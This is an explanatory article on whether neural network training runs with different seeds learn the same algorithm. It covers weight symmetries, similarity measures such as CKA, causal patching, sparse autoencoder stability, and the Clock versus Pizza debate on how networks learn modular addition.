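# What predicts whether training runs converge on one algorithm or diverge

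## What it means for two training runs to learn the same algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. Training starts with random weights. It then feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The whole process, from starting weights to finished network, is a *run*. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and sometimes the programmer also adds random noise. A single number, the *seed*, usually determines all of these. Running the same code on the same data with the same seed gives the same network, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, while changing the seed gives a network with different weights.

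Two training runs can end with different weights and still solve a problem the same way. If they reach the same accuracy, they may have learned one algorithm, or two algorithms that give the same answers on the test. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because an explanation of one network is much less useful if it doesn't fit a network trained from a different seed. Researchers have proposed various predictors of whether runs will converge or diverge, including the architecture, the size of the starting weights, the difficulty of the task, the variety of the training data, and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). Testing any of these predictors requires a clear definition of "the same algorithm".

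Similar accuracy on a standard test is weak evidence that two training runs learned the same algorithm. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT further in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs built to expose shortcuts, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some runs relied on syntax, while others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. All the runs began from the same pretrained model and, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), differed only in the starting weights of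 the final classifying layer and the random batching of the examples.

### Four levels, and a network small enough to check by hand

Two training runs can agree or disagree at four levels. *Behaviour* is the outputs a network gives. The *algorithm* is the sequence of intermediate quantities the network computes to get from input to output, described without reference to individual weights. The *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input or an intermediate quantity. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts.

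Two small networks can solve the XOR task in different ways. The task takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and requires the output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough if each applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) works out Network A, which adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Network B takes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and subtracts twice ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

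| Input | Output of A and B | Hidden activity in A | Hidden activity in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

A and B give the same outputs on the task's four training inputs but use different algorithms. A measures how far apart the two inputs are, whereas B counts the ones and applies a correction when the count exceeds one. Their representations also differ. A has the same hidden activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), while B distinguishes the first pair and has the same activity for the second. Their outputs can also differ on inputs outside the training set, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

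Swapping A's two hidden units, along with their connections, changes only the weights. Multiplying the incoming weights of A's first unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten keeps the output the same for every possible input. The algorithm also stays the same in any sensible description, but the hidden activity for (1, 0) becomes (10, 0). Whether that counts as a new representation depends on whether one cares about distances, so the borders between the levels are partly conventional.

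Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions in two families (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). The families compute different functions that agree on the task. The researchers also tabulated how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs (a *representational similarity matrix*), and matrices from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

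### Why raw weights cannot be compared

The obvious way to compare two networks would be to subtract one set of weights from the other. It fails because many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum over its hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $a_j$ its outgoing weights and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function each unit applies. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so any reordering of the units leaves $f$ alone. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. Training has no preference among them, either: *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that when the starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, a run is equally likely to end at any reordered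 copy of a given solution. Two runs that had learned exactly the same thing would almost certainly store it in different places.

Reordering is the most general of these symmetries, but some activation functions allow others. ReLU units can be rescaled, as in the XOR example, and units with an odd activation function such as tanh can have the signs of their incoming and outgoing weights flipped together. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) found that some ReLU networks have "hidden" symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, and estimated that at initialization these become more likely as networks get deeper and less likely as they get wider.

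The freedom is much larger when there is no nonlinear function between two layers of weights. In a two-layer linear network, the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because the two $Q$s cancel, but it can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by choosing weights for which the hidden activity of a set of items traces the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly.

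In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, some parts can be reordered and others rotated without changing what the model computes. Ordinary feedforward layers allow only reordering, not rotation, because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains. Attention layers consist of several parallel heads, each of which selects earlier parts of the text and copies information from them. These heads can also be reordered. Within a head, an invertible change to the query matrix can be undone in the key matrix, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. Some common ways of encoding word position, such as rotary embeddings, restrict these matrix changes, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026).

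### Ways of comparing runs

**Matching units.** Two runs may learn the same units in a different order, so one way to compare them is to undo the reordering. *Convergent Learning* (2015) recorded the activity of units in separately trained networks, correlated it pair by pair, and looked for the reordering that best aligned the networks. Whole attention heads can be matched the same way. Matching works well when each unit carries one feature. If one run represents a feature with a single unit and another spreads it over five, no reordering will align them, and the runs will look different even though the difference may not matter.

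**Similarity scores.** A second family of methods ignores individual units and compares the overall geometry of the activity. The most widely used score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. Record both networks on the same inputs, put the activity in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with a row per input and a column per unit, and shift every column to average zero. Then

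$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor uniform rescaling affects it. It succeeded in pairing up corresponding layers of networks with different random starts and different widths, where earlier scores had failed.

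CKA between the hidden activity of A and B in the table is 0.04, which seems right. If we give A two extra hidden units that copy B's and set their outgoing weights to zero, CKA rises to 0.92, even though A's output is unchanged for every input and A still computes a difference.

Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this for a closely related score, the correlation between two similarity matrices. As a ReLU network gets wider, the range of scores compatible with one fixed function grows until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. In high-dimensional cases, those limits are close to +1 and −1. The proof shows that networks with these extreme scores exist, but not that training produces them. When they required the sum of squared weights to be as small as possible, the idle units dropped out and, under further conditions, only one geometry remained. Weight decay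 pushes training somewhat in that direction. Braun and colleagues reach a related conclusion for linear networks, where robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to reflect the task, but good generalization alone does not.

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activity varies most, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows, so a small but decisive component can differ without changing the score much. CKA can also fall when two representations put all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows. If two networks behave differently, it is fairly safe to infer that some layer represents inputs differently, unless the final classifying layer accounts for the whole gap. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures,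 stresses that networks can also represent inputs differently and still behave the same.

**Comparing dynamics.** Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, so one can compare networks by how that state changes rather than by the geometry of their states. Dynamical Similarity Analysis fits each network with a matrix that maps its activity at one step to its activity at the next, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two matrices closest together. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used the remaining distance to map the different solutions its runs had found. The method can distinguish systems with similar geometry but different dynamics, according to *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025), and can also recognise shared dynamics across different architectures. The second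 ability is useful because geometry tends to depend on architecture. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA scores clustered by the type of recurrent network. However, the matrix is a linear summary of a nonlinear process, and two networks whose states change in similar ways may still compute their answers from those states differently.

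**Probes and causal patching.** The methods so far measure how similar two networks are, but not what either one computes. A more direct approach is to propose an algorithm and look for its intermediate quantities in each network. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict such a quantity from the hidden activity. No probe could recover the number of ones from network A, because A has the same activity for counts of zero and two. Adding the two idle units lets a probe recover the count, even though A does not use it.

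*Causal patching* guards against that mistake by overwriting part of the activity with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If B is run on (1, 1) with its second unit set to the value it has on (1, 0), the output becomes 2, as "count, then correct" implies. Doing the same to the idle units in A doesn't change the output. I think most practitioners would agree that patching is the strongest of these tests, but passing it doesn't prove that a network uses the algorithm.

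Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a match between a network and a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement it. Several different circuits (subsets of a network's parts) can reproduce the same behaviour within one network, a problem that *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* takes as its starting point. If researchers may use any mapping from a network's activity to the algorithm's variables, however complicated, they can make almost any network fit the algorithm.

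**Out-of-distribution tests.** The last option is to compare the runs' behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, as McCoy and colleagues did. The input (0.5, 0.5) is such a test for XOR. These tests are easy to run, and a clear disagreement proves that the runs computed different functions, but agreement is much weaker evidence because the runs may differ on inputs nobody thought to try. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, planted a backdoor in a digit classifier by training it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Comparisons on clean images missed the change. Their alternative, tensor similarity, is computed from the weights, needs no test inputs, and equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. However, it requires a modified architecture with multiplication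 in place of the usual nonlinear functions. It also still compares only behaviour, though over all inputs instead of a sample, so two networks that computed the same function with different algorithms would score 1.

### Strong and weak universality

*Universality* is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under *strong* universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under *weak* universality, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary components.

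Their experiments favoured the weak form. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group (for instance, to work out which single shuffle of five objects equals two shuffles in a row). The networks they examined used one general scheme, which was to turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and read off the answer. Networks trained from different seeds used different sets of matrices from those available.

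Whether these runs converged depends on how much detail we include in the description of the algorithm. They did if the algorithm is "multiply matrices that stand for the elements", but they didn't if it also includes the choice of matrices. Much of the dispute over how networks learn modular addition concerns which description is right.

### Comparing interpretations without writing one down

Proposing an algorithm and checking it against every network is slow, and for most tasks nobody knows which algorithm to propose. Sun and Toneva therefore study *interpretive equivalence*, the smaller problem of determining whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

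Nobody can list every such network, so their procedure, Congruity, samples them. It finds parts of a network that have no causal effect on the task and alters or removes them, producing variants that should all have the same interpretation as the original. It then takes two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and checks whether the first variant's representation is closer to that of the other network 1 variant or to that of the network 2 variant. If the two networks' interpretations match, the other network 1 variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score approaches 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0. The sampling sets Congruity apart from a single CKA score. In the XOR example, the procedure would scramble A's idle units, which should remove the false resemblance to B.

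Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on transformers they had built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers implemented six interpretations, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same interpretation scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the measure also detects partial similarity between algorithms.

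The second test used pretrained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier manual analysis had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 across them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were closer to GPT-2 models than expected. Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation for this.

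Their theorems show that a large difference between two networks' representations implies different interpretations, provided that the networks behave alike and that small changes in a circuit make only small changes in its representation. A small difference implies a shared interpretation only if the interpretations are detailed. A very coarse interpretation, such as "it maps inputs to the right outputs", fits so many circuits that their representations provide almost no evidence about it. The researcher, not the procedure, determines the level of detail by choosing which alterations to treat as harmless.

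### When the measuring tool diverges

All of this assumes that the measurement method gives stable results, and one popular method, the sparse autoencoder, does not. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that breaks another network's activity into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to find out which concepts a language model represents. It has its own random seed, which sets its starting weights.

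In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if it matched closely in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back out. About 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, and 42% for a smaller autoencoder on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Many of the unshared features had intelligible meanings, so they were not simply noise.

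The percentages depend on the cutoff for a close match and on the autoencoder's design. An older type of autoencoder was more stable across seeds, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders had reported over 90% overlap. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more features. But each comparison used a single language model, so the disagreement can't have come from the model. If autoencoders trained on two different language models matched on 30% of their features, the two models could still be identical. Researchers therefore need a baseline, the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same model, before they can attribute any divergence to the models themselves.

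When we say that something predicts convergence, we therefore have to specify the level at which the runs converge. In the group experiments, the task and training method predicted the general scheme but not the matrices. In the BERT experiments, a shared starting model and shared data predicted accuracy on the standard test to within about a percentage point, but were almost no help in predicting whether a given run would produce a model that could detect that the doctor and the lawyer had swapped places.

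## Architecture: the dispute over how networks learn modular addition

A network's architecture makes some operations easy and others hard, so it could determine which algorithm training finds. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58, the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by 59, so 10 + 8 gives 18 and 40 + 30 gives 11. The task has only 3,481 possible inputs, and small networks can learn to get them all right.

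In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the procedure a small transformer had learned for modular addition, later named Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported a second procedure, Pizza, and found that a network's attention mechanism largely determined which of the two it learned. Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors argue in response that all these networks learn one algorithm. This claim rests partly on a new finding about the networks and partly on a new use of the word "algorithm".

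### Clock and Pizza, step by step

Both procedures begin by placing the 59 numbers around a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers are in order, like the hours on a clock face. At frequency 2 each step is twice as long, so the sequence goes around the circle twice. These points are part of the network's *embeddings*, the vectors it learns to represent its inputs. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies and adds their results.

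Clock adds the two angles. This takes multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

The network then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer $c$, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding. This gives every answer a score, or *logit*:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. Ordinary layers are poorly suited to the multiplication because they form weighted sums and then apply ReLU. Attention is better suited because a head computes weights from the inputs and then uses those weights to sum the same inputs, which in effect multiplies inputs by inputs.

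Pizza does without multiplication. It averages the two points instead:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre. All pairs with the same answer share a line, though not always the same side of the centre. At frequency 1, for example, 0 + 0 and 29 + 30 both have the answer 0, but their midpoints are at nearly opposite ends of a diameter. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. To treat opposite sides alike, the network takes absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute together, as in the first XOR network. Because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, subtracting one absolute value from another also doubles the angle, from $w(a+b)/2$ to $w(a+b)$. The score becomes

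$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor doesn't depend on $c$, so it never changes which answer is ahead at a given frequency, but it can shrink the lead to almost nothing. At frequency 1, the factor is about 0.99 for 10 + 8, where the inputs differ by 2, but only about 0.03 for 30 + 1, where they differ by 29. The points for 30 and 1 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

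A second frequency can make up for this. At frequency 2, the factor for a difference of 29 is almost 1. For a difference of 15 it drops to 0.03, but frequency 1 still gives 0.70. Clock also benefits from several frequencies, but for a different reason. At frequency 1, the correct answer scores only about 0.006 higher than its neighbour, whatever the inputs.

### Turning attention down

Zhong and colleagues began with two one-layer transformers. In Model A, every attention head gives both inputs the same fixed weight, so attention can only add them, while Model B has ordinary attention. Model A is the Pizza network and Model B is the Clock network, although one sentence in the paper swaps the names.

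Their most direct test was to delete all but one circle from a network's embeddings. Model A's accuracy was then 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm's weak case. Model B's accuracy didn't vary with a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% accuracy and Model B reached 100%.

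To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* captures whether a score responds in the same way to small changes in either embedding:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

where $S$ is a sample of input–output triples and "sim" is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients match and $s_g$ is 1. Clock multiplies each embedding by parts of the other, so its gradients generally differ.

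*Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread of that score over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference alone determines the score, as in an ideal Pizza network, and close to 1 if the difference doesn't affect the score. Model A had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. For Model B, the values were 0.33 and 0.85.

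*The Clock and the Pizza* then interpolates between the two architectures. If $M$ is a head's attention matrix and $J$ a matrix of ones, the network uses $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $\alpha$ is the *attention rate*. At 0 the network is like Model A, and at 1 it is like Model B. Each run received a random attention rate, and runs in one batch also received a random width between 32 and 512. Runs with low attention rates showed signs of the Pizza algorithm and runs with high rates showed signs of Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them.

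The boundary moved towards higher attention rates as the networks got wider. At width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network with full attention after several tries. They attribute the shift to extra width improving the ordinary layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. This is plausible, but the experiments don't separate this effect from the other effects of width.

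The boundary persisted with a different activation function and with separate embeddings for the two inputs. However, some networks seemed to use Clock for some circles and Pizza for others, and a full-attention network showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. Each run had a different attention rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often runs with identical settings learn different algorithms.

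### Most runs had no clean circles

The plots that show the sharp boundary include only networks with circular embeddings. These made up 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. The shares for two-, three- and four-layer transformers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Adding the non-circular one-layer networks to the plots made the boundary noisier.

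So architecture predicted the choice between Clock and Pizza in about a third of one-layer runs and a much smaller share of deeper ones. The other runs may not all have used a third algorithm. The test for circularity takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, measures how well a single wave fits each one, and requires an average fit of at least 99.5%. A network with slightly impure waves would fail but might still compute its answers in much the same way. Some of the non-circular networks had Pizza's symmetric gradients and its dependence on a − b.

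### Clock-like outputs without multiplication

The two formulas describe a network's outputs, which don't reliably show how the network computes them. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks with constant attention, the architecture of Model A. In the one they examined most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores and the Pizza formula 86%, even though the network's attention could not multiply the inputs.

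The cause was a second, weaker wave at twice each main frequency. Its contribution to the scores is proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is positive where Pizza's factor is close to zero. For example, $-\cos(w(a-b))$ is almost exactly 1 for a difference of 29 at frequency 1. The second wave therefore raises the scores where Pizza's factor is weak and makes them depend less on a − b. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, Pizza fitted 99% of the variance and Clock 85%.

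Zhong and colleagues had noticed a correction of the same form in Model A, but removing it lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. They conjectured that the correction develops early and weight decay later prunes it. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2, and the correction mattered more in their model. This fits the conjecture, but other settings also differed.

They also worked out how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and favours answers at twice that angle. Summed over many neurons with evenly spread directions, this approximates an integral:

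$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

In the main network, the sum came within 3% to 5% of the integral. The account held for many but not all of the other seeds. In 100 of the 151 runs, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in another 27 runs, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons had a mismatch.

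Researchers still distinguish between the Clock and Pizza procedures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests which formula describes networks trained with several different learning rules. Each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores built from the other, so a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other. A better test is to add Pizza terms to the Clock fit. This raised the explained share of variance by at most 0.0012 in the trained networks, compared with 0.19 in an artificial Pizza network. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed. The trained networks clearly have Clock-like outputs, but given Yip and colleagues' result, such outputs alone can't establish that a network multiplies.

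### One strategy for every network

The first reply, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes a strategy that covers both procedures. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, each whole number from 0 to 90 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

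The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors, but the networks do something similar with approximate remainders. One group of neurons in Model A has frequency 15. A wave with 15 cycles across 59 numbers repeats about every 3.93 steps, so a neuron that responds strongly to 20 also responds strongly to 16 and 24. This is roughly a test of the remainder after division by 4. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an *approximate coset*. Neurons at another frequency pick out a different set, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to the sets for all the frequencies.

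McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, about four randomly chosen frequencies should give the correct answer a 50% chance of a reasonable lead. Networks trained on moduli up to several thousand followed a logarithmic curve, with similar results for both kinds of attention. The exception was a simple network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used about half as many frequencies as the modulus. That would be 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding learned embeddings or another layer cut this to a handful, and they don't know why.

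The strategy rests on a claim about individual neurons. Before ReLU, a first-layer neuron should compute

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R),\qquad \theta_a = 2\pi f a/59,$$

a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same frequency $f$ and two *phases*, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, that shift the peaks. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing neurons with their best-fitting waves, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Accuracy stayed at 100% across most of the combinations, for transformers with either kind of attention. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

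Clock and Pizza are still different procedures in Zhong and colleagues' sense. McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to a textbook search method that two programmers can implement with different data structures, and they allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could implement it. They explain in an appendix that they use "algorithm" for the whole network's strategy, whereas earlier work used it for what the circuit at one frequency computes. Runs can therefore converge on the approximate remainder strategy but diverge in how they carry it out, much like the group-composition networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

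Relabeling can also make an apparent difference disappear. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, while those trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the dense spectrum to the order in which researchers had put the numbers. If each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, multiplication becomes addition.

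### The shape of the first layer

The second reply, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks, even those with full attention. This claim doesn't depend on redefining anything.

Their theorem groups the two-wave neurons above by frequency and assumes that the two phases follow the same distribution over a continuous range. If the two phases are equal within every neuron, the group carries only two quantities, $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$. These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. Otherwise the group carries four quantities, which give the separate positions of a and b on their circles and trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the torus produces the disc. This loses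 the order of the two inputs, which doesn't affect their sum, and crowds nearly opposite pairs together at the centre, which is Pizza's weakness.

Clock's circle of summed angles can't arise under these assumptions, because Clock depends on multiplying a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, and the assumed neurons contain no products. Since the assumptions already exclude Clock, the evidence against it has to come from trained networks.

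The strongest evidence comes from Models A and B themselves, which Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each model, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the first-layer neurons before ReLU, and both models had the disc.

| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (full attention) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 | Zhong and colleagues |
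| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% | Zhong and colleagues |
| First-layer variation within two dimensions | over 99% | over 99% | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |

For a larger sample, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures: a transformer with constant attention, a transformer with full attention, a plain network that adds the two embeddings, and a plain network that concatenates them (takes them side by side). Two appendices specify 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 altogether, though the main text can be read as giving 703 as the total.

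They recorded the input pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal a = b, so the peaks show how well the phases are aligned. In the transformers and the adding network, most peaks lay on or near the diagonal. In the concatenating network, they were widely scattered.

The comparison between architectures used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. Between the two transformers, the distance was 0.024 when calculated from each neuron's peak and 0.018 when calculated from its centre of activity. A table in the appendix gives 0.034 and 0.021 for the same comparisons, but this inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion. Between either transformer and the concatenating network, the distance was 0.17 to 0.21. The difference between the two transformers was small, but larger than chance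 would explain.

This method pools neurons from hundreds of runs, so it could hide differences between individual runs. Another test examined runs separately, using *Betti numbers*, which count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows of a shape. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The test used 100 seeds for each model and depths of one to three layers. The first layer was mostly a disc in both transformers and the adding network, and a torus in the concatenating network. Later layers showed a disc or a circle in the transformers and the adding network, while the concatenating network changed directly from a torus to a circle. Some discs appeared in the final scores, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a ring whose hole was too small for the software to detect.

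Zhong and colleagues had seen signs of the same split. In their side experiments, a one-layer plain network that concatenated its embeddings had much higher distance irrelevance than one that added them, and was less likely to have circular embeddings. Both groups therefore found that how a network combines its two inputs strongly affects what it learns, but they disagree about attention.

### What the reply settles

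The first-layer finding looks solid. The disc appears in the original Clock network and in hundreds of new ones, and McCracken and colleagues' replacement test suggests that full-attention networks can reach the right answers without products in the first layer. The two kinds of transformer compute nearly the same intermediate quantity at that layer. The interpretation of Clock in which attention passes a clean circle of summed angles to the next layer is probably wrong.

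The claim that attention makes no difference is harder to support. Two dimensions can hold 99% of the variation while the remaining 1% contains something important, a weakness that also affects CKA. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that some first-layer neurons in full-attention networks contain a wave in a + b, and describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. The replacement test can't rule out that these a + b terms matter, because it measures accuracy, and a network could shift from Clock-like to Pizza-like scores without getting any answers wrong.

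The single-circle experiment supports the same conclusion. With one circle left, Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b. A pure Pizza network should fail on nearly opposite pairs, since no second circle remained to compensate. The reply doesn't explain this result.

The original measures also still separate the two transformers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using every possible triple, instead of the 100 that Zhong and colleagues had sampled. The distance between the two transformers was 0.775 on this measure and 0.208 on distance irrelevance, both far larger than on phase alignment. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rightly point out that neither measure classifies every network correctly, and they argue that both only detect whether a neuron's two phases differ. But they also write in an appendix that the two transformers are very close on all the measures,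 which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.775 on gradient symmetricity.

The new runs don't repeat the original experiment either. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, all at once, using the AdamW optimizer with a weight decay of 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs in batches of 59, using Adam with a weight decay of 0.000025 for full attention and 0.000001 for constant attention. The two optimizers apply weight decay differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the decay was almost certainly much weaker in the newer runs. The two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates. These settings can't be the whole reason for the disc, since Models A and B both have it, but they could affect how strongly full attention departs from it. The new experiments also cover only full and constant attention, with nothing in between, so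 they don't test the boundary between the two or how it shifts with width.

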